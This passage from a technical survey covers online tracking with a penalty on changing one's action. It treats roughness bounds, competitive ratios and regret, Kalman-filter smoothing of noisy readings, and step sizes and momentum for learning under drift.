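The tracking loss has curvature 1, and $\kappa$ is the penalty weight on the squared speed $\dot x_t$. If one time step is one unit of time, $\kappa$ corresponds to $r$. The bound comes from the control described earlier, an exponential filter that moves at speed $(\theta_t-x_t)/\sqrt\kappa$. This filter needs no forecast and no knowledge of the target's statistics.

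They measure the target's roughness by

$$\omega(h)=E\int_0^T|\theta_t-\theta_{t-h}|^2\,dt,$$

the squared distance that the target moves within a time $h$, added up over the whole path. (For times before the start, $\theta_0$ takes the place of the earlier target.) Steady drift gives about $v^2h^2T$ and a random walk gives about $s^2hT$. A jump of size $J$ adds $J^2h$, because for a time $h$ after the jump the target is $J$ away from where it was.

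The proof is short. At the filter's speed the penalty is $\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot e_t^2/\kappa=\frac12e_t^2$, which equals the tracking loss at every moment, so the total cost is simply $E\int e_t^2\,dt$. The action is an average of past targets in which the target $h$ ago has weight $e^{-h/\sqrt\kappa}/\sqrt\kappa$. The lag is therefore the same weighted average of the distances $\theta_t-\theta_{t-h}$. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so if the agent starts on target,

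$$\text{lowest cost}\;\le\;\text{filter's cost}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\int_0^\infty e^{-h/\sqrt\kappa}\,\omega(h)\,dh .$$

The weights fade over a time $\sqrt\kappa$, so the bound depends mostly on how far the target moves within that time. If the agent starts off target by $e_0$, the integral in the bound is doubled and the bound has an extra term $\sqrt\kappa\,e_0^2$.

No other agent can do much better. Over any interval $h$, the target's movement equals the agent's own movement plus the change in the lag. If the target moves far, the agent must have moved fast or lagged, and both cost something. Taking $h=\sqrt{2\kappa}$ turns this into a lower bound for an agent that starts on target,

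$$\text{lowest cost}\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{12}\,\omega(\sqrt{2\kappa}),\qquad \kappa\le T^2/2 .$$

The argument does not assume that the future is unknown, so it also applies to an agent that knows the whole path in advance. If $\omega(h)$ grows like $h^a$, the lowest cost grows like $\kappa^{a/2}$, and foresight can change only the constant factor.

The table gives these rates, including those for the fractional Brownian paths described earlier. The last column shows how much the filter's root-mean-square lag grows when the penalty weight doubles.

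| Target | $\omega(h)$ grows as | Cost grows as | Effect on lag of doubling $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth movement, agent starts on target | $h^2$ | $\kappa$ | +41% |
| Fractional Brownian, $H=0.75$ (persistent) | $h^{1.5}$ | $\kappa^{0.75}$ | +30% |
| Random walk | $h$ | $\sqrt\kappa$ | +19% |
| Occasional jumps | $h$ | $\sqrt\kappa$ | +19% |
| Fractional Brownian, $H=0.25$ (jagged) | $h^{0.5}$ | $\kappa^{0.25}$ | +9% |

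Lowering the penalty weight therefore helps least on jagged paths. Halving the weight halves the cost of following a smooth target but reduces it by only 16 per cent on the jagged path.

The rates are exact but the constants are loose. For a long random walk with $\kappa=9$ and $s=0.5$, the two bounds are 0.09 and 0.75 per unit of time, and the lowest achievable cost is about 0.375. Nutz and Voss also find the constant for a known path that is smooth apart from a few jumps, where the cost for small $\kappa$ is about $\sqrt\kappa\,(\tfrac12e_0^2+\tfrac14\sum J^2)$. A starting gap costs twice as much as a jump of the same size because the agent can start moving before a jump it foresees. The smooth part adds only a term of order $\kappa$, so nearly all the cost comes from the jumps and the starting gap when $\kappa$ is small.

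They apply this to a trader whose ideal strategy contains sudden large trades. The trader follows the filtered version of that strategy until shortly before the deadline, then steers to the required final position. This smoother trading adds at most order $\sqrt\kappa$ to the cost of moving the market price.

### The best possible ratio to hindsight

When the path's roughness is unknown, researchers compare the agent's total cost with the lowest total cost that any sequence of actions could have achieved on the same path. The *competitive ratio* of a rule is the largest value, over all paths, of the first cost divided by the second. As in the basic model, the agent sees the current loss before it acts and knows nothing about later ones. The loss need not be quadratic, and its shape may change from step to step.

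Goel, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Online Balanced Descent*, find the best possible ratio for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least $m$ everywhere. With $r=\lambda/m$, it is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+4r},$$

or about 3.5 for $r=9$.

The proof that no rule can do better uses a target that stays at the agent's starting position for a long time. An agent that moves during this time incurs a cost where staying still would cost nothing, so its ratio is infinite if the path ends there. The agent therefore has to wait. The last loss is so steep that the agent must then reach a new position in a single step. With $\lambda=9$ and a distance of 10 degrees, the penalty for this step is 450. With hindsight, the agent would have set off early, reaching 5.1 degrees two steps before the end and 7.2 degrees one step before, at a total cost of 127. The ratio is 3.54. The planning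 agent's path after a 10-degree jump has the same total cost, because the hindsight path is that path run backwards.

A very simple rule achieves this ratio. At each step the agent minimises the current loss plus the change penalty, as the myopic agent does, but multiplies the penalty by

$$c=\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4r}} .$$

For $r=9$, $c$ is 0.28, so the agent acts as if the penalty ratio were 2.54 instead of 9. In one dimension with a quadratic loss, this agent, which prepares for the worst, moves at exactly the same speed as the planning agent that expects the target to stay put or follow a random walk. The speeds match because $c=1/(1+r')$ and $r'(1+r')=r$, so the effective ratio $cr$ equals $r'$. The formulas that Bhuyan and colleagues give for the two rules also coincide in this case.

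### A milder worst case when the curvature is constant

That example works only because the last loss is steep. In the basic model the curvature never changes, and the agent's worst case is much better than 3.5.

Consider a target that oscillates with frequency $\omega$, and let $g=2(1-\cos\omega)$, which is close to 0 for slow swings and equals 4 for a target that flips at every step. With hindsight, the best action reproduces a share $1/(1+rg)$ of the swing. If an agent smooths as though the penalty ratio were $\rho$, its cost divided by the cost in hindsight works out as

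$$\frac{(\rho^2+r)(1+rg)}{r\,\big(1+\rho(1+\rho)g\big)} .$$

At the planner's speed, $\rho(1+\rho)=r$, so $g$ cancels and the result is $1+\rho^2/r=1+\delta$ at every frequency. For $r=9$ this is 1.72. Any path is a sum of swings at different frequencies, and their contributions add up because the costs are quadratic. The cost at the planner's speed is therefore at most 1.72 times the cost with hindsight on any path that starts on target. The single jump gave the same factor, with a planner's cost of 127 without notice and 74 with unlimited notice. Because $\delta$ is below 1, the factor stays below 2 however heavy the penalty is.

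A target that moves irregularly is therefore less of a danger for a designer than a loss that suddenly steepens. A foot moving from flat ground to a ledge is closer to the case that produces 3.5.

### Ratios under weaker assumptions

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, drop strong convexity and require only that the loss at a distance $d$ from its minimiser exceeds its minimum by at least $\frac m2d^2$. The loss may have several dips, as long as it does not fall below this parabola.

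Under this condition, an agent that ignores the penalty and goes straight to the target has a ratio of at most $1+4r$. This improves on an earlier bound whose leading term was $6r$, and an example in the basic model shows that the new bound is tight. If the target flips between $+1$ and $-1$ at every step, with $m=1$ and $\lambda=9$, an agent that follows it exactly incurs a penalty of 18 per step. The best path barely moves and has a total loss of 0.49 per step, which is 37 times less.

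If the losses are also convex, taking the penalty into account helps. Zhang and colleagues multiply the penalty by $1/(1+\sqrt r)$ and prove a ratio of at most $1+2\sqrt r$.

| $r$ | Best possible, strongly convex | Weighted rule, convex with quadratic growth | Penalty ignored, quadratic growth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.5 | 7 | 37 |
| 99 | 10.5 | 20.9 | 397 |
| 999 | 32.1 | 64.2 | 3,997 |

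For large $r$, dropping strong convexity but keeping convexity roughly doubles the guaranteed bound. Without convexity, the bound grows in proportion to $r$. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any weighting of the penalty would improve on that.

These rules are simpler than the method researchers studied first, *online balanced descent*. It moves the previous action to the nearest point where the loss has fallen to a chosen level, and picks that level to balance the penalty against the remaining loss. Chen, Goel and Wierman (2018) introduced it in *Smoothed Online Convex Optimization in High Dimensions via Online Balanced Descent* to find out which losses allow good ratios when the agent sets many numbers at once. For convex losses in general, every rule's ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. Goel and Wierman then showed that strong convexity removes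 this dependence, with a ratio of $3$ plus a term proportional to $r$.

Goel and colleagues found that the method's ratio still grows at least as fast as $r^{2/3}$ for any setting of the balance. In one of their examples, a series of losses leads the agent round a large circle while the best path stays near the centre, so the agent never gets closer to it. To remedy this, they pull the agent more strongly towards the current minimum.

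### Why the best weight is below the true price

An agent does better by underweighting the penalty for changing its action because its objective omits the effect of any remaining gap on later steps. The same omission made the myopic agent too slow. Lowering the weight partly makes up for it, but lowering it too far makes the agent chase movements that will soon reverse.

Goel and colleagues' result shows both effects. If the agent multiplies the penalty by $c$, its ratio is at most

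$$\max\left(\frac1c,\;1+cr\right).$$

The first term grows when the agent follows the target too quickly, the second when it follows too slowly, and the two are equal at the best $c$. The table compares four weights for $r=9$. The middle columns give the agent's cost relative to the best cost in hindsight, on long paths in the basic model. The last column gives the guarantee for any strongly convex losses.

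| Multiplier $c$ | Effective penalty ratio | Steady drift | Target flips every step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalty ignored) | 0 | 1.00 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.25 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.91 | 4 |
| 0.28 (Goel and colleagues) | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 3.5 |
| 1 (true price) | 9 | 10 | 1.02 | 10 |

At the true penalty, the guarantee of $1+r$ is tight because steady drift attains it. With constant curvature, the ratio at every other frequency lies between the ratios for drift and flipping, so the worst case is always in one of these two columns. The two ratios are equal at the planner's speed, and no other fixed speed has a lower maximum ratio.

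### Regret and path length

A ratio is uninformative when the best path is expensive, because even a small multiple may be a large amount. *Dynamic regret* is the difference instead: the agent's total cost minus that of a comparison path $u_0,u_1,\dots,u_T$. No fixed bound on this difference can hold for all paths, since larger jumps make it larger. The bounds therefore depend on the comparison path's *path length*,

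$$P_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|u_t-u_{t-1}| .$$

Zhang and colleagues bound the regret of the agent that uses the true price ($c=1$). Let $D$ be the width of the range in which all actions lie. In the notation used here, the regret is at most

$$\lambda\left(\tfrac12|u_0-x_0|^2+D\,P_T\right).$$

The bound follows from how the agent chooses its action. The sum it minimises is at least as curved as the penalty, so choosing $u_t$ instead of $x_t$ would raise that sum by at least $\frac\lambda2|u_t-x_t|^2$. Adding this up over all steps, most terms cancel, and what remains is the starting gap plus

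$$\lambda\sum_t(u_t-u_{t-1})\cdot(u_{t-1}-x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the comparison path's movement multiplied by the agent's distance from that path. The distance can't exceed $D$, which gives the bound.

The bound is useful when the best path seldom moves. If $P_T$ grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret shrinks to zero. Under steady drift, the bound is too loose to be of much use. With $v=0.5$, $\lambda=9$ and a range of 100 degrees, it allows an average regret of about 450 per step, while the myopic agent's excess over exact following is 10.1.

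A low weight on the movement penalty improves the ratio but increases the regret. When the target flips between $+1$ and $-1$, an agent that stands still at 0 has a path length of zero and a loss of 0.50 per step. The myopic agent also loses 0.50 per step if it uses the true penalty. If its weight is lowered so that it moves at the planner's speed, it loses 0.84 per step. Its regret relative to standing still then grows by 0.34 per step without limit, even though its total loss is never more than 1.72 times the hindsight optimum.

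Goel and colleagues' own regret bound, which limits the comparison path's total penalty, needs $c$ to be at least $1-1/(4r)$, or about 0.97 for $r=9$. At that value the agent has both guarantees, but the bound on its ratio rises from 3.5 to 9.75.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this compromise by running two agents, one with the low weight and one with the true penalty, and combining their actions. At each step, the method computes the cost of each agent's choice. If the costs differ greatly, it takes the lower-cost action. Otherwise, it uses a mixture that depends on which agent has done better recently. For convex losses with quadratic growth, the total cost stays within a constant of the $1+2\sqrt r$ guarantee, and the regret is of order $P_T+\sqrt{T\log T}$.

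The extra term shrinks slowly. Its guaranteed upper bound after 10,000 steps is still $0.24\lambda D^2$ per step, about half the largest possible penalty for a single move. After a million steps, the bound is about 6 per cent of that penalty. The mixture may well do much better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little on short runs.

### Several dimensions and mixed paths

When the agent sets several numbers at once, the worst-case rule and the planner's rule are no longer the same. Bhuyan and colleagues study a version of the worst-case rule that keeps the true penalty for changing the action but adds an extra pull towards the target. The smallest curvature determines the strength of this pull in every direction.

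In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and $\lambda=9$, this rule closes 13 per cent of the gap per step in the steep direction, while the planner closes 28 per cent. If the target wanders at random in the steep direction, the rule's expected cost exceeds the planner's by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Bhuyan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the target's random moves have some variance outside the flattest direction.

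They simulated a ten-dimensional target 1,000 times for each of several distributions of the random steps, including some with frequent extreme values. An agent that used the planner's speed in each direction had a cost barely above the optimum. They then replaced some of the random steps with adversarial ones. The worst-case rule had a lower cost than the planner's speed only when more than roughly a fifth of the steps were adversarial. That threshold depends on the curvatures and adversary they used, so it isn't a general rule, but it suggests that designing for the worst case is worthwhile only if adversarial steps are fairly common.

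### Tracking with an average of recent actions

In some problems, the target applies to an average of recent actions. *Smoothed Online Optimization for Target Tracking* (Zeynali, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a computing cluster that divides its capacity between training AI models and answering users' requests. Customers who train models care about the average capacity they receive over a period. The operator has to meet user demand at each moment, but learns what it is only after dividing the capacity. Pausing and restarting large training jobs is expensive, so the operator is penalised for changing the division.

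The cost at each step is

$$\left|\frac{x_t+x_{t-1}+\dots+x_{t-w}}{w+1}-\tau_t\right|^2+f_t(x_t-u_t)+\frac\lambda2|x_t-x_{t-1}|^2 ,$$

where $\tau_t$ is the visible target for the average over $w+1$ steps and $u_t$ is a hidden target that the agent sees only after acting. The loss $f_t$ has curvature of at least $m$.

Zeynali and colleagues first analyse a myopic agent that is told $u_t$ in advance. Its competitive ratio is at most

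$$1+\frac{\lambda(w+1)^2+2w^2}{m(w+1)^2+2-2w^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. With $w=0$ this is $1+\lambda/(m+2)$, the ratio of $1+r$ that an agent using the true price has in the simpler problem. A longer window makes it worse. For $m=1$ and $\lambda=9$ the bound is 4 with no window, 10.5 when the average covers two steps and 30.7 when it covers three. With four steps the denominator reaches zero and the guarantee disappears. Today's action stays in the average for several steps and may have to be offset later, which a myopic agent doesn't consider.

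Their practical algorithm doesn't receive $u_t$ in advance. Once $u_t$ is revealed, it computes what the informed agent would have done and uses that agent's past actions in place of its own when choosing the next move. This keeps it from drifting away from the informed agent. With no window, $f_t$ of constant curvature 1 and $\lambda=9$, their theorem limits its cost to about 2.2 times the informed agent's, or 8.7 times the best cost achievable in hindsight.

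Another algorithm also uses predictions of the hidden target, which may be unreliable. It does better than the version without predictions when the predictions are accurate, and it keeps a worst-case guarantee however wrong they are. A parameter sets how heavily the algorithm relies on the predictions, and heavier reliance weakens the guarantee. In a test on recorded workloads from Google Cloud, the algorithm performed nearly as well as the informed agent.

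### The lag at a given moment

All these guarantees concern total cost, so they limit the lag at any one moment only very loosely. Suppose the target drifts by 0.5 degrees per step for 10,000 steps, with $m=1$ and $\lambda=9$. Following it exactly gives a total cost of 11,250, so a ratio of 3.54 allows about 39,800. An agent could follow the target exactly except for a single gradual excursion, about 97 degrees off target and back, that adds the remaining 28,600. The ratio alone doesn't rule out this error, although at the planner's speed the agent is never more than 1.27 degrees behind on this path.

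A low ratio does not guarantee close tracking. When the target flips at every step, an agent that never moves incurs a total penalty only 3 per cent higher than that of the best path in hindsight, yet it is always off by the full amplitude. The ratio is low because tracking the target closely would add more in movement penalties than it would save in error. If a machine has a hard safety limit on its error, the designer has to check the error directly.

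The roughness bounds are somewhat more informative, because the filter's total cost is its squared lag summed over time. In the random-walk example with $\kappa=9$ and $s=0.5$, the mean squared lag is at most 0.75, so the expected share of time the filter spends more than 2.6 degrees off target is at most one ninth. The bound doesn't determine when those times occur.

The lag can be bounded at every step only if the target's speed is bounded. If the target moves by at most $v$ per step, an agent that adjusts at the planner's speed lags by at most $r'v$, compared with the earlier bound of $rv$ for the myopic agent. Goel and Wierman prove a related result for more general losses. If successive losses differ only slightly, online balanced descent stays accurate in every round as well as in total.

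## When is it right to lag?

If an agent sees its target exactly, lagging reduces its change penalty but never makes it more accurate. But most agents see the target through noisy sensors or samples, and smoothing averages out the noise but causes some lag. If a target moves randomly by a tenth of the noise per step, the most accurate agent smooths as though its penalty ratio were 9.5, even when there is no penalty for changing its action.

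### The error of a smoothed reading

Suppose the agent receives a reading $y_t=\theta_t+\varepsilon_t$, where the errors $\varepsilon_t$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The myopic agent treats the reading as the target, so $x_t=x_{t-1}+\alpha(y_t-x_{t-1})$. With $q=1-\alpha$ as before, the lag follows

$$e_t=q(e_{t-1}+\Delta\theta_t)-\alpha\varepsilon_t .$$

The latest reading error enters with weight $\alpha$, the one before with $\alpha q$, then $\alpha q^2$, and so on. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to

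$$\alpha^2\sigma^2(1+q^2+q^4+\dots)=\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+2r}.$$

With $r=9$, smoothing divides the noise variance by 19. The same factor appears in neural network training, where Chen and colleagues find that momentum $\beta$ reduces sampling noise as much as multiplying the batch size by $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, as long as the weights stay fixed. For $\beta=0.95$, or $r=19$, this factor is 39.

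A target that drifts by $v$ per step adds the lag $rv$ found earlier. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2+\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2v^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+2r}+r^2v^2 .$$

These formulas apply when the agent reads the current target, moves, and then incurs its error. If it has to act before the reading arrives, the lag under drift is $(1+r)v=v/\alpha$, as found earlier. For a random-walk target, acting before the reading adds $s^2$ to the mean squared error at any $\alpha$, so the best $\alpha$ stays the same.

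### The best smoothing weight under drift

A larger $r$ reduces the noise and increases the lag. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives

$$r(1+2r)^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{v^2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha\approx\left(\frac{2v}{\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\text{ when }\alpha\text{ is small.}$$

If the target drifts eight times faster, the best smoothing weight is about four times larger. At the best weight, the squared lag is slightly less than half the remaining noise variance.

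In the running example, a joint's target drifts by 0.5 degrees per step and the agent has $r=9$. By this formula, that much smoothing is right only if the readings are typically off by 28 degrees. If they are typically off by 1 degree, the best $r$ is 0.7, which gives a typical error of 0.73 degrees. With the same readings, $r=9$ gives a typical error of 4.5 degrees, compared with 1 degree from following the raw readings.

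### Muth and the Kalman gain

For a random-walk target with step variance $s^2$, the lag's variance is $r^2s^2/(1+2r)$, as before, and the noise adds to it:

$$\frac{\sigma^2+r^2s^2}{1+2r}.$$

This is smallest when

$$r(1+r)=\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

The same equation gave the planning agent's speed, with the penalty ratio $\lambda/m$ in place of $\sigma^2/s^2$. When the noise is large compared with the steps, the best $\alpha$ is close to $s/\sigma$.

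So far this shows only which exponential smoother is best. In 1960, John Muth answered whether another way of using the past readings would do better. Milton Friedman had assumed that consumers forecast their income by exponential smoothing, but his only justification was that it was plausible. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains how Muth worked backwards from Friedman's rule to find a process for which it gives the best linear forecast. The process is a random walk observed through independent noise. In Friedman's case, the random walk is the part of income whose changes last, and the noise is the part that disappears by the next period. The same forecast is best for every future period, because the lasting part is as likely to rise as to fall.

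QuantEcon derives the result with the Kalman filter, a method that weights each new reading according to how uncertain the agent still is about the target. Let $P$ be the variance of that uncertainty just before a reading. The best estimate moves a fraction $K=P/(P+\sigma^2)$ of the way towards the reading, and the remaining variance is $K\sigma^2$. The target's next step adds $s^2$. Once the filter has settled, $P$ is the same before every reading, so

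$$P=K\sigma^2+s^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{K^2}{1-K}=\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The fraction $K$ is the Kalman gain. It equals the best $\alpha$ above, because substituting $K=1/(1+r)$ turns one equation into the other. No other linear rule has a smaller mean squared error, and no nonlinear rule does either if the steps and the noise are Gaussian. QuantEcon's example has steps of size 1 and noise of size 5, and its program computes a gain of 0.181, which corresponds to $r=4.5$.

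The next table compares the two kinds of motion for noise of size 1. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Movement per step | Best $\alpha$, drift | Typical error | Best $\alpha$, random walk | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.23 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

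Steady drift calls for a faster response than random steps of the same size because its movements add up in one direction. A designer therefore needs to know more than the size of the target's steps to choose $\alpha$.

### The penalty as a filter

Read backwards, Muth's result says that a myopic agent with

$$r=\frac{1-K}{K}$$

is the best estimator of a random-walk target, although it does nothing but minimise a tracking loss plus a change penalty. The reason is that its two terms act as two pieces of evidence. The tracking loss pulls it towards a reading with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the penalty pulls it towards an old estimate with error variance $P$. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives $\lambda/m=\sigma^2/P$, and this equals $(1-K)/K$.

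If $s=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, then $K=0.095$ and $r=9.5$. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts a gain $K$ into the time constant of an exponential average, $-1/\ln(1-K)$. Here the time constant is ten steps, which is also $\sigma/s$. The following table shows the effect of using the wrong penalty.

| Penalty | $r$ | Error variance from noise | Error variance from lag | Typical error |
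|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ten times too small | 0.95 | 0.345 | 0.003 | 0.59 |
| Best | 9.5 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| Ten times too large | 95 | 0.005 | 0.473 | 0.69 |

A rough estimate of $s/\sigma$ is good enough, because an estimate that is double or half the true value raises the typical error by only about 11 per cent.

Drift makes an excessive penalty much more harmful. With $v=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, the best ratio is 13.2 and the typical error is 0.23. A penalty ten times too small raises the error to 0.52, and one ten times too large raises it to 1.33, which is worse than not smoothing at all. Even a slight drift hurts an agent whose penalty is tuned to a random walk. At $r=9.5$, adding a drift of 0.03 per step to the random steps of 0.1 nearly doubles the mean squared error.

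The best penalty also depends on whether the agent plans. Statisticians often smooth a whole record at once by penalising changes along the fitted path. Economists do this with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which separates trends from short-term fluctuations by penalising changes in the trend's slope. *A Functional Hodrick Prescott Filter* (2013) extends the filter to more general data and shows that, with independent Gaussian disturbances, the best penalty weight is still the noise-to-signal ratio.

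For a penalty on changes in level, the noise-to-signal ratio is $\sigma^2/s^2$, or 100 in the example. A planning agent that treats each reading as the target and expects the target to stay put should also have a penalty ratio of 100, because it then moves as fast as a myopic agent with a penalty ratio $r'$ of about 9.5, the solution to $r'(1+r')=100$. An engineer who set a myopic agent's penalty ratio equal to the noise-to-signal ratio would make the penalty more than ten times too large.

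A constant penalty is also wrong at the start. If the agent begins with no idea where the target is, the Kalman filter moves all the way to the first reading, about halfway to the second and a third of the way to the third. By the tenth reading this fraction, the gain, is 0.13, and it is falling towards 0.095. An agent with a constant $r=9.5$ needs seven steps to halve its initial error. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) compares the filter with an exponentially weighted average and finds that they differ most, and for longest, when the target moves very little relative to the noise.

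### Learning with a constant step size

A learning algorithm faces the same trade-off when the best parameters change while it learns. It usually can't observe them directly. It gets only a noisy gradient from each batch of data, and moves by a step size $\eta$ times that gradient. When the loss has curvature $m$, $\eta m$ corresponds to $\alpha$, as with the gradient steps described earlier, and gradient noise of variance $\sigma_g^2$ acts like observation noise of variance $\sigma_g^2/m^2$.

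Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2023), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a bound for losses whose curvature lies between $m$ and $L$. The mean squared distance from the best parameters is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$(1-m\eta)^t e_0^2+\frac{\eta\sigma_g^2}{m}+\left(\frac{v}{m\eta}\right)^2 ,$$

where $e_0$ is the starting error and $v$ limits the target's root-mean-square movement per step. The starting error fades, but the noise and drift terms remain. Their sum is smallest at

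$$\eta=\left(\frac{2v^2}{m\sigma_g^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

provided this doesn't exceed the largest step the theory allows, $1/(2L)$. With $\sigma=\sigma_g/m$, the fraction closed per step again grows as $(v/\sigma)^{2/3}$.

When $v/\sigma_g$ is at least $\sqrt{m/(16L^3)}$, the algorithm should take the largest allowed step, as it would without noise. Below that threshold, a smaller step is better. For $m=L=1$, the threshold is a target speed of $\sigma_g/4$ per step.

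The bound has to cover targets that always move in the same direction, so the $\alpha$ it gives is too large for a random walk. For $s=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, it gives $\alpha=0.27$, almost three times the Kalman gain, and this makes the mean squared error 77 per cent higher than necessary.

When drift is slow, the best step size is small, so the algorithm recovers slowly from a bad start. Cutler and colleagues therefore begin with the largest step size and lower it in stages, halving its distance from the best one at each stage. With $m=L=1$, $v=0.01$, $\sigma_g=1$ and a starting error of 10, their formulas give about 80 iterations for a constant step size and 18 for a decreasing one, ignoring constant factors. The Kalman filter's gain falls over time for the same purpose.

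The average error over many runs is of little use when a system runs only once and its target moves irreversibly. Cutler and colleagues show that, if extreme noise and extreme movements are rare enough, the squared error in a single run is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most the best average level times a factor of order $\log(1/\delta)$. They also extend the guarantees to targets that move in response to the algorithm's own decisions, such as when a lender's approvals change people's credit scores. The algorithm then tracks an equilibrium, which is a decision that is best for the data that decision produces.

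### One jump or many small steps

A single limit $v$ on the movement per step describes irregular targets poorly, since it treats a target that jumps once like one that jumps at every step. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, instead adds up the squared movements over all $T$ steps,

$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)^2 .$$

He studies a learner that estimates the target before each reading arrives. For direct readings with independent errors, he proves that the total expected squared error is at most

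$$\frac{e_1^2}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2T+\frac{W}{\alpha^2},$$

with one term each for the start, the noise and the lag. Under long steady drift the last two terms are exact, because $W/T$ is close to $v^2$ and the lag with this timing is $v/\alpha$.

Moving 10 degrees in one jump gives $W=100$, while moving the same distance in 100 equal steps gives $W=1$. The path length from the previous section is 10 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. With $\alpha=0.1$, the lag term in the bound is 10,000 for the jump and 100 for the gradual movement, whereas the actual totals are 526 and about 90. Spreading out the movement helps a great deal, but less than the bound suggests, because the bound is loose for isolated jumps.

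If the learner starts on target, Khodadadian's tuned step size is

$$\alpha=\left(\frac{2W}{\sigma^2T}\right)^{1/3},$$

as long as this is at most 1, and the total error stays below $2(\sigma^2T)^{2/3}W^{1/3}$. Under steady drift the tuned value is about 21 per cent below the best one, because he simplifies the noise term before minimising. Choosing it requires knowing $W$ and $\sigma^2$. He also gives a method that combines several step sizes when they are unknown.

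Khodadadian also proves a lower bound on the error of any estimator, including one that waits for all $T$ readings before estimating. For Gaussian noise and a budget $W$ within a certain range, any estimator has a total error of at least a constant times $(\sigma^2T)^{2/3}W^{1/3}$ on some target path. A constant step size therefore achieves the best possible rate, even though it uses only past data.

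A rough calculation shows why future data can't improve the rate. Averaging $n$ readings leaves an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and a target that moves by $v$ per step can travel $vn$ in that time. The movement can't be distinguished from noise until these two quantities are about equal, which happens when $n$ is about $(\sigma/v)^{2/3}$. With later readings, the estimator can average on both sides of the moment in question, which roughly doubles the useful data but doesn't change how $n$ grows with $\sigma/v$.

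The result applies only to the worst path. On a straight path, an average centred on each moment has no lag. The constant is also 2 in the upper bound but 1/4096 in the lower one, so hindsight could still reduce the error considerably in practice. For $T=1000$, the theorem covers targets whose typical step is between about 0.0001 and 0.18 times the noise.

Smoothing works less well when errors persist, so that a sensor that reads too high now will probably read too high at the next step. If the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart is $\chi^k$, Khodadadian's noise term grows by a factor of up to $\tau=(1+\chi)/(1-\chi)$, which is 3 for $\chi=0.5$ and 19 for $\chi=0.9$. The tuned $\alpha$ then shrinks by a factor of $\tau^{1/3}$, and the guaranteed total error grows by a factor of $\tau^{2/3}$. He proves that no estimator can avoid this growth when the target moves slowly enough.

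The factor $\tau$ applies when the agent's memory is much longer than the time over which the errors stay correlated. With $\alpha=0.095$ and $\chi=0.9$, the noise variance is 9.8 times what it would be with independent errors, which is about half of $\tau$. If the errors persist for much longer than the agent's memory, smoothing hardly reduces them, so increasing the penalty mostly adds lag.

**Slow learning from discounted rewards.** Khodadadian's framework also covers reinforcement learning, where an agent estimates its expected long-run reward. Each update relies partly on the agent's previous estimate. In the simplest case, with one state, each update closes a fraction of the gap between the estimate and the true value equal to the step size times one minus the discount factor. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 0.1 per cent. If the true value drifts by $v$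 per update, the estimate ends up $1000v$ behind, a hundred times as far as if each update closed 10 per cent of the gap.

### When averaging gradients makes tracking worse

Momentum also smooths noise by adding a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) compares it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no momentum, on losses with curvature between $m$ and $L$. Its bound for momentum has start, noise and drift terms, like the bound by Cutler and colleagues. At the same step size $\eta$, momentum multiplies the start term by $1/(1-\beta)^2$ and the noise term by $1/(1-\beta)$, or by 100 and 10 for $\beta=0.9$. The drift term changes by at most a constant factor.

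The bound requires $\eta\le m(1-\beta)^2/(4L^2)$, so the largest step allowed at $\beta=0.9$ is a hundredth of that at $\beta=0$, and smaller steps make tracking slower. Sahu and colleagues prove that, when drift is spread evenly over time, the worst-case total excess loss of a momentum method with similarly restricted steps grows at least as fast as $(1-\beta)^{-2/3}$. That is a factor of 4.6 for $\beta=0.9$ and 22 for $\beta=0.99$. After an abrupt change, such a method can follow outdated gradients for a number of steps proportional to $(L/m)/(1-\beta)$.

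Many of their experiments use larger step sizes than the theory allows. The table gives the mean squared error of heavy ball, the standard form of momentum, after 5,000 steps on a 100-dimensional quadratic loss with noise variance 0.5.

| Step size $\eta$ | Momentum $\beta$ | SGD | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.23 | 2.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.63 | 5.27 |
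| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.54 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.72 | 244 |

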